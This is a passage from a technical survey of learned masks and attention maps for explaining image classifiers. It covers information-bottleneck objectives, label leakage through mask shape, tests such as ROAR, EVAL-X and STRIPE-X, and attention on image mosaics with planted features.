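Later methods in this family penalize information in similar ways but multiply by a mask or an attention map. In *InfoMask*, Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each location, the network draws a random value, squashes it to between 0 and 1, subtracts a threshold, and sets any negative result to zero. This removes some locations completely and leaves others at partial strength. Radiographs have no planted features, so they compared the mask with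 hand-drawn boxes around the diseased areas. On average, 44% of the area that the mask selected lay inside the box, against 34% for the best competing method, but the mask missed 80% of the box. One would expect this from an objective that favors keeping just enough evidence, and it makes the mask a poor outline of the disease.

Lai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Approach to Spatial Attention Learning*, attached an attention map to a middle layer and rounded its values to a small set of learned levels. With a VGG network, their model misclassified 4.10% of CIFAR-10 test images. The plain network's published error was 7.77%, but a bottleneck with no attention map already reached 4.64%, so the map probably accounts for little of the improvement. They also pasted coloured blocks onto CIFAR-10 pictures and counted how often the attention map stayed similar among pictures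 whose predicted class didn't change. With blocks 8 pixels wide, the map stayed similar for 99.8% of these pictures, compared with 79.6% for the attention model of Jetley and colleagues. With blocks 16 pixels wide, the rates were 18.4% and 7.1%. A map should stay stable when the added block is irrelevant, but a map with the same value everywhere would score 100%, so this test can't establish that the map marks the right pixels.

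Noise can also be used to measure information in an already trained network. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues add noise to the middle layers and report, in bits, how much information each image region provides. This produces a sensitivity map after training, which the classifier doesn't use to reach its answer.

### Masks that switch pixels on and off

Zhmoginov and colleagues apply the bottleneck to the image itself. Their description $z$ is the masked image $x \odot m$, in which $m$ is an array of ones (pixel visible) and zeros (pixel hidden). Training minimizes

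$$\beta\, I(x \odot m;\, x) - I(x \odot m;\, y)$$

The masked image should carry little information about the original and a lot about the label. Written out with entropies, and without the constant $H(y)$, this is

$$\beta\left[H(x \odot m) - H(x \odot m\,|\,x)\right] + H(y\,|\,x \odot m)$$

Each of the three entropies needs its own treatment, and so does the sampling of the mask.

**Sampling.** Each pixel is visible with its learned probability $\rho$, decided by an independent Bernoulli draw. The classifier receives each pixel's value and a marker showing whether it is visible, so a visible pixel becomes $(x, 1)$ and a hidden one becomes $(0, 0)$. Without the marker, the classifier could not tell a hidden pixel on MNIST from the black background.

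**A differentiable substitute.** Training adjusts a network by following derivatives, and a yes-or-no draw has none that are useful, since a tiny change in $\rho$ usually leaves the result unchanged. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the draw with a smooth function of $\rho$ and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. For a choice between two outcomes, it can be written as

$$\tilde m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\left[\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

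where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $T$ is called the temperature. For $\rho = 0.9$ and $u = 0.3$, the result is 0.66 at $T = 2$, 0.94 at $T = 0.5$, and within two millionths of 1 at $T = 0.1$. A low temperature brings the mask close to on or off but makes the estimated derivatives erratic. A high one gives steadier derivatives for a mask that is partly grey, and a grey mask lets dimmed pixels through, which is what the on/off design was meant to prevent.

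The classifier's cross-entropy on masked images is an upper bound on $H(y|x \odot m)$, the uncertainty about the label given the masked image, so this part of the objective is an ordinary classification loss.

**Information in the masked image.** The entropy $H(x \odot m)$ is harder, because it involves the probability of every possible masked image. Zhmoginov and colleagues bound it with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder $q$ compresses its input into a short random code $z$ and a decoder $g$ reconstructs the input from the code:

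$$-\log g(x \odot m) \le \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[-\log g(x \odot m\,|\,z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\,|\,x \odot m)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term on the right is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the code. The decoder has to reproduce the mask everywhere, but the pixel values only where the mask is open. The two terms are therefore larger for a ragged mask over fine detail than for a simply shaped mask around a flat area. They measure how hard the masked image is for this autoencoder to encode and reconstruct, which may not match its true information content. Zhmoginov and colleagues note that such autoencoders favour smooth reconstructions and handle sharp edges badly.

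**Randomness of the mask.** The remaining entropy, $H(x \odot m|x)$, corrects for randomness in the mask that the autoencoder would otherwise count as information. If $\rho$ were 0.5 at all 784 pixels of every MNIST image, the mask would contain 784 random bits that no autoencoder can compress, though they carry no information about the image. The model therefore subtracts the entropy of the draws, $-\sum\left[\rho\log\rho + (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)\right]$. Zhmoginov and colleagues got better convergence when they computed this sum from the sampled mask rather than from the probabilities alone. They suspect that the smooth substitute for sampling introduces a bias that would otherwise keep the correction from cancelling the random bits that the autoencoder counts.

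The masks were very sensitive to the coefficient $\beta$. If it was slightly too low, $\rho$ rose to 1 and the whole image became visible. If it was too high, $\rho$ fell to 0 and the whole image was hidden. Zhmoginov and colleagues tried two remedies. One stops the autoencoder from influencing the mask once its loss falls below a threshold, and the other keeps adjusting $\beta$ so that the loss stays within a chosen range. Both bring the autoencoder loss to a value that the designer picks in advance. These values were 12 for MNIST with rectangles, 25 for CIFAR-10 with rectangles, and 50 for images with several digits. The designer therefore partly determines how much of the image a finished mask reveals, so the total size of a mask does not measure how much evidence the task requires.

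### Rectangles in half of the images

Zhmoginov and colleagues added rectangles to half of their images. The rectangles were 3 to 10 pixels in size, light to mid-grey on MNIST and randomly coloured on CIFAR-10. If the two sides vary independently, the average rectangle covers about 5% of an MNIST image and 4% of a CIFAR-10 image. The task is to spot the altered images, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

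Accuracy was about 98% on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10 for both training and test images. The masks stayed closed on most images without a rectangle, so total mask size was a strong predictor of the label. Total mask size separated the two classes better on CIFAR-10, although the masks fitted the rectangles better on MNIST. An appendix plots the average mask value inside and outside the rectangle but gives no numbers for how much better the fit was on MNIST.

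The 98% accuracy shows that the mask network can find rectangles, but it gives little evidence about whether the classifier uses the pixels that the mask reveals. Since the mask opens only when it detects a rectangle, the mask network has already solved the task, and the classifier can simply check whether anything is visible. This label leakage is almost unavoidable here, because an image without a rectangle contains nothing that a correct mask should show.

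In the same paper, Zhmoginov and colleagues also tried an objective that does not reward class information in the mask itself. On the rectangle images, the resulting mask was open along the border of the picture and nearly closed in the middle, wherever the rectangle was. Accuracy was still close to 100%, even though the mask did not show where the rectangle was. The average opening in the middle varied slightly with the presence of a rectangle, and the classifier could recover the label by averaging the visible pixels.

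Zhmoginov and colleagues suggest that the mask network's receptive field explains why the masks fitted better on MNIST but separated the classes better on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, each output of that network depends on a window about 40% of the image size, or roughly 11 pixels across, which is just larger than the biggest rectangle. On CIFAR-10, the window covers nearly the whole image. A possible mechanism is that an output with a small window can detect a rectangle only if it is close to one, so the mask can open only near the rectangle. Without the rest of the image, the output may also sometimes respond to a thick pen stroke as if it were the edge of a rectangle, which would make the mask's total size less reliable. An output with a window covering nearly the whole image can respond to a rectangle anywhere, so the mask as a whole reacts more dependably, but nothing forces it to open in the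 right place.

This explanation is plausible and consistent with how the distractors faded in Achille and Soatto's maps, but Zhmoginov and colleagues did not test it. Their two set-ups also differ in the autoencoder's target, in colour, and in the background, since a grey rectangle stands out more on a mostly black MNIST image than a coloured one does in a busy photograph. A proper test would change only the receptive field, on a single dataset. If the hypothesis is right, the maps fit well on MNIST partly because the designer chose a receptive field about the size of the planted feature, and nobody knows that size beforehand for a real photograph.

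A grey rectangle is useful for testing whether a map carries meaning because the rectangle has none outside the task. When a mask opens on a dog's face, the network may have learned to favour faces in general. A network is unlikely to have learned a general preference for grey rectangles, so if the mask opens on one, the reason must be either the labels or the rectangle's appearance.

The experiment does not separate the two, because a mask network that opened on every flat rectangle, relevant or not, would produce the same pictures. A flat rectangle with sharp edges is unlike anything else in MNIST, and Zhmoginov and colleagues deliberately made it low in entropy, so a mask can show it while passing very little information. The experiment lacks a control in which every image contains a rectangle but the label depends on the digit. That control would test whether the mask closes over the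 rectangle and opens on the digit. The CIFAR-10 pictures with pasted digits come closest, because information about a conspicuous, irrelevant object did fade there, but they involve a different model and no scored map. The rectangle results therefore support only the claim that a mask trained on labels alone can find a small, simple region that determines the label.

### One small digit among larger ones

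In their second set of experiments, Zhmoginov and colleagues included irrelevant objects of the same kind as the relevant one. They placed two or four MNIST digits in the quadrants of a 56 by 56 pixel canvas and shifted each by up to 4 pixels. The label was the value of the smallest digit, which measured 18 by 18 pixels on the two-digit images and 14 by 14 on the four-digit images. The other digits kept their original size of 28 by 28 pixels.

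For the vast majority of images, the mask hid everything except the area around the small digit. In rare cases it also let through some pixels of a larger digit. For the four-digit images, the appendix plots the average mask value inside and outside a circle of radius 8 around the small digit, again without giving the numbers. The circle covers 6% of the canvas, so a mask that matched it exactly would hide 94% of the image.

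In most runs, the classifier reached about 95% accuracy with two digits and 90% with four, where guessing gives 10%. In some runs, accuracy was 10 or 20 points lower on test images than on training images. Zhmoginov and colleagues attribute this gap to overfitting, because the mask network and the classifier together have more capacity to memorise the training images than a classifier alone. If the model has memorised some training images, its maps for them may reflect those particular images more than any general rule about small digits.

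Accuracy drops from 95% to 90% with more distractors, but the decisive digit also shrinks from 18 to 14 pixels, which makes it harder to read whatever surrounds it. An unmasked classifier trained on the same images would show how much of the lost accuracy is due to the mask. Zhmoginov and colleagues recommend this comparison for datasets where the relevant feature is unknown, but they report the distractor accuracies without it.

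This experiment is stronger evidence about meaning than the one with rectangles. All the objects are digits, and the larger ones are more conspicuous, so a map that merely marked ink, edges or "digits" would mark all of them and put most of its mass on the larger ones. The learned masks favored the small digits instead. Label leakage is also a less obvious shortcut here. Every image contains a small digit, so the mask opening does not reveal the class, and the mask would need ten distinguishable patterns to reveal the label.

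This mask network doesn't need to compare the digits to find the smallest one, however. The small digit is always the same size, so the network could simply open the mask on strokes that form a 14-pixel digit. The architecture suggests that it uses this simpler rule. By a rough count from the layers listed in the appendix, each output depends on a square about half as wide as the canvas, which is too small to contain all four digits. If the sizes varied, so that a 20-pixel digit was sometimes the smallest and sometimes the largest, the network would have to compare the digits.

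When Zhmoginov and colleagues repeated the distractor experiment with the objective that gives no credit for class information in the mask, the masks were almost indistinguishable from the earlier ones. This is reassuring because the same change had ruined the map in the rectangle experiment. They also ran both experiments with masks randomly enlarged before classification, to guard against label leakage, and got nearly identical results. The work first appeared at a workshop in 2019 and then in the proceedings of a European machine-learning conference in 2020.

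### Learned masks since 2025

Recent methods mostly keep the on/off idea and drop the autoencoder. They penalize the area of the mask, which is easy to compute and treats a flat patch and a detailed one of the same size alike. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) trains a mask that preserves a classifier's prediction, with one penalty on the sum of the mask values and another on $|m - m^2|$. The second penalty is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. Instead of the Gumbel-softmax method, training uses the straight-through estimator, which applies a hard threshold and then computes derivatives as if the threshold weren't there.

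*EXP-CAM* (2025) uses the same trick and adds a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, because the area penalty alone often leaves scattered specks. This is direct evidence that masks are compact because of an added preference for compactness, not because the visible evidence must be sufficient. The method also fills the hidden area with random noise and requires the classifier's prediction to stay the same, so the visible pixels must be enough on their own. In both papers the mask explains a classifier's prediction but plays no part in producing it, so these masks are closer to gradient maps than to the masks of Zhmoginov and colleagues.

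Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, uses the bottleneck's name for a method that learns no mask. During training, the method computes how strongly each pixel affects the concentration of the predicted probabilities, smooths the result, and treats roughly the top fifth as foreground. Extra loss terms then reduce the variation of the sensitivity in the background. Accuracy rose by 0.30 to 2.52 points in all 20 combinations of dataset and network, though Shu doesn't claim statistical significance and states that the method doesn't estimate the classical bottleneck quantities. Because the threshold is relative, the method assigns a foreground to every image, even one with nothing relevant in it, whereas the on/off masks could stay closed on an image without a rectangle.

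The closest recent relative of the 2019 model is the one by Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*. They train a mask network and a classifier together and replace hidden areas with noise that has the same mean and spread as the image:

$$x_{\text{masked}} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot n$$

Although the mask is continuous, the noise $n$ prevents a later layer from restoring a dimmed pixel by rescaling it. At $m = 0.1$, the pixel contributes one part signal to nine parts noise, and multiplying by ten amplifies both. Instead of using an information bound, the loss compares the distribution of mask values in each image with a target distribution whose values are mostly near 0 or 1. The target's average is 0.29, but the trained masks averaged about 0.5 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so they revealed considerably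 more than intended.

On CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, an ordinary classifier reached 75.5% accuracy. The jointly trained classifier reached 73.8% on full images and 67.0% on masked ones. On ImageNet, masking lowered accuracy by only about two points. When Formby and colleagues removed the penalty on mask values, the masks turned uniformly white and accuracy on masked CIFAR-100 images rose to 74.9%. Zhmoginov and colleagues saw the same collapse when $\beta$ was too small. Training for classification alone gives the model no incentive to hide anything, so the map results from the penalty on visible pixels, which lowers accuracy on small images.

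Formby and colleagues' nearest equivalent to planted features was to cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and place them on unrelated backgrounds, such as a beach or a forest. The masked classifier got 60.0% of these images right, against 57.2% for the ordinary one. This small gain suggests that the masks remove some misleading background. They interpret a mask as showing pixels that were sufficient for the prediction from the masked image, not everything that contributed to the prediction from the full image. When the two predictions differ, something outside the mask affected the full-image prediction.

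They also report a failure to expect on MNIST. On medical scans with large black margins, hiding the margins was often enough to satisfy the penalty on mask values, so training did not force the mask to select among the remaining pixels. On ultrasound images, the mask frequently kept the whole central area. MNIST images are also mostly black, so a mask with a fixed area budget can meet it by hiding empty background. The mask will then outline the digit whether or not the digit is related to the label.

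## When the shape of the mask gives away the class

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish class A from class B using only the pixels that a mask network leaves visible. If the mask network is complex enough and covers the whole image, it can determine the class by itself. It can then hide everything in images of class A and show one arbitrary pixel in images of class B, so that the classifier only has to check whether anything is visible. Accuracy is perfect, but the map is useless because the visible pixel has nothing to do with the difference between the classes. Zhmoginov and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective allows this problem, known as label leakage.

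The objective can even favour a mask that leaks the label. Suppose the label is the shade, white or grey, of a square 5 pixels wide somewhere on an MNIST image. As in the earlier calculation, a correct mask passes about 10 bits, most of them for the square's position. A leaking mask shows nothing when the square is grey and the top left pixel when it is white. That pixel is black in almost every image, so the masked image carries about one bit, which is the label. With a penalty of 0.05 per bit, the loss is 0.51 for the correct mask and 0.05 for the leaking one.

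### Five digits and four anchors

Zhmoginov and colleagues built a dataset to provoke this failure. They took MNIST digits from 0 to 4 and added four solid rectangles, called anchors, to each image. The anchors have no bearing on the label, but they are flat, so the penalty for showing them is small. A mask can also use them to encode the class, since showing none of them or exactly one gives five distinguishable patterns, one for each digit.

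The trained masks selected anchors and often avoided the digit's pixels altogether, yet the classifier still reached about 99% accuracy on the masked images. To check whether it relied on a code in the mask's shape, the researchers enlarged each mask by opening a randomly placed rectangle in it. Every pixel that was visible before stayed visible, so a classifier that used the content of those pixels should have lost little accuracy. But accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits, compared with 20% for guessing.

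Accuracy may have dropped partly because the classifier had never seen such masks. When the researchers trained it further on enlarged masks, accuracy for the worst digit, 2, rose to 70.3%. Unfamiliarity therefore probably explains a good part of the drop, although a retrained classifier can also use the digit pixels that the random rectangles uncover.

In a final run, they enlarged the masks throughout training. The masks now opened mainly on the digits and seemed to select the parts that distinguish one digit from another. Average accuracy on enlarged masks stayed above 93% for every digit.

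Enlargement works because the information penalty applies to the original mask, while the classifier receives the enlarged one. In the two-class case, whenever the random rectangle covers the signalling pixel, images of both classes look the same and the classifier can only guess. If this happens in a fraction $p$ of images and the classes are equally common, accuracy cannot exceed $1 - p/2$, which is 85% for $p = 0.3$. A pixel of the digit, by contrast, is just as informative when its neighbours are visible too. Enlargement makes a code unreliable but does not rule it out, since a mask could repeat the signal in several places and a single random rectangle would rarely cover all of them.

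Another remedy is to give the mask network a receptive field about the size of the decisive feature, so that the mask far from a digit cannot depend on which digit it is. A further remedy is the objective that does not reward class information in the mask itself. On the anchor images, it produced masks that covered the digits, were nearly independent of the label and allowed 94% accuracy. This run also added background noise so that showing the background was penalized.

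### Stripes and negative space on house numbers

Leakage also appeared on photographs without anchors. Zhmoginov and colleagues trained their model to predict the number of digits in photographed house numbers from the SVHN (Street View House Numbers) dataset. The masks depended on the target chosen for the autoencoder loss. At intermediate targets, most masks opened around the digits. At lower targets, many had alternating open and closed lines, either horizontal or vertical. Stripes are presumably easy for the autoencoder to reproduce, and half the lines of a photograph are enough to count digits. These masks need not contain a code for the class, but they are still misleading, because the hidden lines are no less relevant than the visible ones.

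At even lower targets, the masks hid the digits and showed the area around them, because the digits' many sharp edges counted more toward the target than a plain wall did. The shape of the visible area still indicated the number's length. Masks for one-digit numbers were almost entirely open, and those for four-digit numbers were mostly closed. The average mask value alone predicted the number of digits with 59% accuracy, three points below the classifier that received the masked image. The 59% is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy of always guessing the most common length. The small gap between the two classifiers is more informative because it suggests that the visible pixels added little.

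Whether this counts as a failure depends on the task. Zhmoginov and colleagues remark that if all digits had the same proportions, it would be reasonable to look at the space around a number. When they enlarged the masks during training, their open areas were nearly always on the digits.

### Ten digits from one pixel

The information bottleneck shares this problem with methods that limit or penalize the number of selected features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied two such methods, L2X and INVASE, which train a network to select a few input features together with a classifier that sees only the selection. They proved that if the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of features selects at most one pixel. The classifier can identify the class from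 the pixel's location, and MNIST needs only ten of its 784 locations for this. If the label is uncertain, different selections can stand for different probabilities.

To detect such codes, they introduced EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on images in which each pixel is randomly masked with probability one half. Since these masks are unrelated to the image, EVAL-X cannot learn a code from them. They also proposed REAL-X, which trains its own classifier in the same way and then uses that classifier to train the selecting network. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimization as REAL-X but trains the two networks together. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of a classifier that sees the whole image. That full-image classifier reached 97.8% accuracy on MNIST.

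| Method | Accuracy of its own classifier | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected one pixel per image, often a black one in the background, and its classifier still identified 96% of the digits. BASE-X signaled a 1 or a 7 by selecting few or no pixels. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X is the most informative, because the two differ mainly in whether the classifier can adapt to the selections.

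The EVAL-X figures need some caution because EVAL-X is extrapolating when it receives a very sparse selection. In training, each pixel is visible half the time, so an image shows about 392 pixels, give or take a few dozen, and practically never just one. The extrapolation hardly matters for L2X, since no single pixel of an MNIST image could identify the digit 96% of the time. It matters more for INVASE and BASE-X, where part of the drop may come from unfamiliar masks.

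A more serious objection is that a network can encode the label and still pass EVAL-X. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated this on film reviews labelled as positive or negative. They first predicted the label from the whole review and then selected the ten words most typical of that label. EVAL-X classified 83.7% of these selections correctly, against 92.5% for the full reviews. The drop is within the 10% that Hsia and colleagues allowed before counting a method as detected. Someone with access to EVAL-X can also search each review for a word that makes it return the desired label. A mask network could presumably do the same on MNIST by classifying the digit as a 7 and then showing whichever fragment of a stroke looks most like a 7.

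### Leakage in tests that remove pixels

Leakage can also distort the tests that researchers use to compare maps. One common test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with a fixed value and trains a new classifier on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the map has presumably found the important pixels. But the new classifier can also learn from the shape of the removed area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two sources. If $x'$ is the altered image, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $C$ the class, then

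$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'|M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M|x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third cancels some of the second if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. With a fixed fill value the mask is easy to recover, so the third term is close to zero and cancels almost none of the leakage. The same holds for the masks of Zhmoginov and colleagues, because their classifier receives a marker that shows which pixels are hidden.

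The effect can make a good map look bad. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a map marks the object exactly. Removing the object leaves a hole on the same side, so the new classifier learns to locate the hole and accuracy doesn't fall.

Rong and colleagues measured this effect by training a standard network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values. They made the masks from eight kinds of gradient map, and the best masks allowed almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for the full images. So a mask can carry nearly all the class information that a classifier extracts from a CIFAR-10 picture. But some of that information may be the object's outline, and recognising a truck by its outline is legitimate. The experiment can't distinguish this from an arbitrary code in the masks.

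Gradient maps can also leak the class in a way that most learned maps cannot, because they usually show sensitivity for one chosen class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved that if the chosen class is the true label, the highest-ranked features can predict the label better than the complete input does, because the map can leave out evidence against the label. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of readmission based on a hospital note, but omitting the word "denies" from "denies chest pain" could raise the apparent chance to 80%. Features selected by a map computed from the input alone cannot, on average, predict the label better than the complete input, so a learned mask of this kind can leak only what the mask network has inferred from the image.

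Rong and colleagues propose filling the removed pixels less conspicuously. They replace each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and add a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all of them together. With a fixed fill value, the ranking of the eight methods when the most important pixels were removed first was unrelated to the ranking when the least important were removed first (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, because their test without retraining, called ROAD ("remove and debias"), gave similar rankings to the test with it in under 1% of the computing time.

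### A definition of encoding

None of this work provided a general criterion for when a map leaks. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply one. Let $v$ be the set of pixels that the mask shows in some image, $a$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the mask selects exactly $v$. The mask encodes if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

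$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

In words, the label $y$ still depends on whether the mask selected these pixels, even when their values are known. The single-pixel mask from the beginning of this section meets this condition. A fixed window over the top left pixel shows black for every label, so the pixel's value doesn't help predict the label, but knowing that the mask selected this pixel reveals it. The mask therefore encodes the label.

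Puli and colleagues describe three kinds of encoding. In position-based encoding, the location of the visible pixels indicates the class. In prediction-based encoding, the mask shows the fragment that best suggests a label the network has already inferred from elsewhere in the input, much as in the film-review experiment. In marginal encoding, one part of the input determines which other part matters, but the mask leaves out the first part.

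Their example of marginal encoding uses three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is heads, the label copies $a$ with probability 0.9. If $c$ is tails, it copies $b$ with probability 0.9. The map shows whichever of $a$ and $b$ the label copies and never shows $c$. Suppose it shows $a$, which is heads. Given only that $a$ is heads, the probability of a "heads" label is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. But because the map shows $a$ rather than $b$, $c$ must be heads, which raises the probability to 0.9.

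By the same definition, a correct mask can also encode the class. When only half of the images contain a rectangle, a mask that correctly stays closed on the others reveals their label. Zhmoginov and colleagues explain that this is why the objective that gives no credit for class information in the mask failed on those images, since it rejects any mask that opens only when a rectangle is present. A designer can avoid the conflict by planting a feature in every image, such as a red or a blue square, so that the mask has a feature to reveal for each class.

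Tasks that depend on comparison are harder to fix. If the label is the smaller of two digits and the sizes vary, a mask that shows only the smaller digit is a marginal encoding, because one can't tell from the visible digit alone that it is the smaller one. A non-encoding mask would also have to show enough of the other digit to compare their sizes.

Puli and colleagues use the definition to grade tests. A test detects encoding weakly if the best possible score always goes to a map that doesn't encode, and strongly if every map that doesn't encode scores above every map that does. ROAR meets neither standard, and EVAL-X meets only the weak one when scored by the log-probability it assigns to the correct label. This is compatible with the film-review result, because Hsia and colleagues scored EVAL-X by accuracy and a related ranking measure, so a word that barely tips the prediction could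 count as much as conclusive evidence. Puli and colleagues get a strong test, STRIPE-X, by subtracting from the EVAL-X score a multiple of the mutual information between the label and the choice of mask, given the visible values.

The comparison of the tests uses images of 64 by 64 pixels, each made of four patches. The two left patches show a colour, and the two right patches each show a cat or a dog. The colour determines which of the two animal patches gives the image its label. Higher scores are better, and a map that shows nothing has an EVAL-X score of −0.69.

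| Map | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the deciding animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based encoding | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal encoding (deciding animal only) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gave two of the encodings the same score as the best map, while EVAL-X ranked them below the best map but above the fixed map. REAL-X, which was designed to prevent encoding, produced the marginal encoding on the whole dataset when it was limited to one patch. Training the classifier on random masks therefore prevents arbitrary position codes, but the chosen mask can still leave out the part of the image that determines which other part matters.

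A strong detector may not rank maps sensibly. A map that shows nothing in any image doesn't encode, so STRIPE-X ranks it above the map that finds the deciding animal but omits the colour, even though the second map is more useful for finding the relevant pixels. STRIPE-X is better understood as a warning that part of a map's predictive power comes from something the map doesn't show.

### Which leakage each test detects

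| Test | What it detects | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the masks alone | Class information in the mask's shape or position | Misses marginal encoding when the choice alone says nothing about the label, and flags legitimate outlines |
| Open extra areas at random | Codes that depend on certain pixels staying hidden | Misses codes repeated across the image |
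| Remove the marked pixels and retrain (ROAR) | No kind reliably | Can give encodings the best score and a correct map a bad one |
| EVAL-X | Arbitrary position codes | Can rank prediction-based and marginal encodings above maps that don't encode |
| STRIPE-X | All three kinds, if its estimates are accurate | Flags correct masks that stay closed for one class |
| Compare the map with the relevance mask | Codes that use pixels outside the planted feature | Misses codes that use pixels inside it |

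STRIPE-X is hard to apply to per-pixel masks because it requires an estimate of how likely each selection is, given the visible values. This is feasible when a map chooses one of four patches. But an on/off mask over 784 pixels has $2^{784}$ possible selections, and almost every image gets a different one, so the estimate would need strong simplifying assumptions.

The last test in the table is the simplest, and synthetic images make it possible. In the anchor experiment, the designer knows where the digit is, so a low share of visible pixels on the digit reveals the code even at 99% accuracy. The test fails when the code lies within the planted feature. For example, a mask network could show the top of every 3 and the bottom of every 8. Every visible pixel would then lie inside the relevance mask, but the classifier could distinguish the digits just by which half was visible. Random enlargement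 can reveal this, because uncovering the other half would cause errors in a classifier that relies on the code but not in one that uses the shape of the strokes.

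## Attention weights on image mosaics and sets of digits

Attention weights always add up to 1, so they cannot hide a whole image as an on/off mask can. Researchers on language models, where the weights apply to words, have disputed whether a high weight marks the part that mattered.

Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), asked whether attention weights in text models agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as derivatives or the effect of deleting the word, and whether different weights would have changed the output. The answer to both was largely no, according to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of trained models and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals, and found many that gave nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed the conclusion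 in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They read the original argument as requiring an explanation to agree with other measures and to be exclusive, meaning that no very different weights give the same prediction. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later found such alternative weights for text classification but not for question answering or for inference between sentences.

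These experiments can't determine whether the original weights were right. When attention and derivatives disagree about a word, checking which is right requires knowing which words decide the label, and ordinary text doesn't include that information. In 2022, two research groups tested attention on inputs assembled from CIFAR-10 pictures and MNIST digits, where the designer knows which parts decide the label.

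### One decisive picture among nine

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, define a task they call selective dependence classification. Each input is a mosaic of $m$ segments, $x_1, \dots, x_m$. One of them, the foreground segment, determines the label:

$$y = g^*(x_{i^*})$$

To generate a mosaic, a program picks the foreground segment's index $i^*$ and the label $y$ at random. It draws the foreground segment from the distribution for that label and the other segments independently from a common background distribution. In training, the model receives the mosaics and labels but never $i^*$. At the level of segments, this design meets all four conditions for a known answer: the foreground segment determines the label, the other segments don't predict it, the evidence appears only once, and its position is random.

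Their focus-classify attention model applies the kind of attention that Jetley and colleagues use to whole segments. A focus network $f$ scores each segment, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and a classification network $g$ receives only the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp f(x_j)}{\sum_k \exp f(x_k)}, \qquad \tilde{x} = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad h(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(g(\tilde{x})\right)$$

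If the segments are pictures, $\tilde{x}$ is those pictures superimposed. When one segment has a weight of 1, $\tilde{x}$ is that picture alone, and when the weights are equal, it is a faint blend of all nine.

The measure of success, FT (for "focus true"), is the share of mosaics in which the foreground segment gets the highest score:

$$\mathrm{FT} = P\left(f(x_{i^*}) > \max_{j \ne i^*} f(x_j)\right)$$

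A random focus network would have an FT of 11% with nine segments. FT is the pointing game applied to segments and is just as lenient, because a foreground weight of 0.2 counts as a success if every other weight is lower.

### Accurate models that focus on the wrong segment

Pandey and colleagues found three ways such a model can be accurate even when its focus is wrong. They demonstrated each one on mosaics of nine points in a plane, with 200 mosaics for training. All three models reached 100% accuracy with an FT of about 70%.

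In the first error mode, the focus network mistakes one foreground class for background. Suppose the foreground classes are car, plane and bird, all equally likely, and the focus network scores every car and plane higher than any background picture, but every bird lower.

| Label | Share of mosaics | Highest-scoring segment | Model's answer | Focus correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1/3 | The car | Car | Yes |
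| Plane | 1/3 | The plane | Plane | Yes |
| Bird | 1/3 | A background picture, such as a frog | Bird | No |

The classification network learns to output "bird" when it receives a frog, because background pictures reach it only when the mosaic contains neither a car nor a plane. Accuracy is 100% (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3), but FT is 67% (2/3). In the example by Pandey and colleagues, there was a pair of linear networks with perfect accuracy and FT, but training didn't find it.

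The attention map for a bird mosaic highlights the frog, although the model's output depends on the bird. Replacing the bird with a car gives the car the highest weight and changes the answer to "car". As with label leakage, the choice of segment itself carries information about the class.

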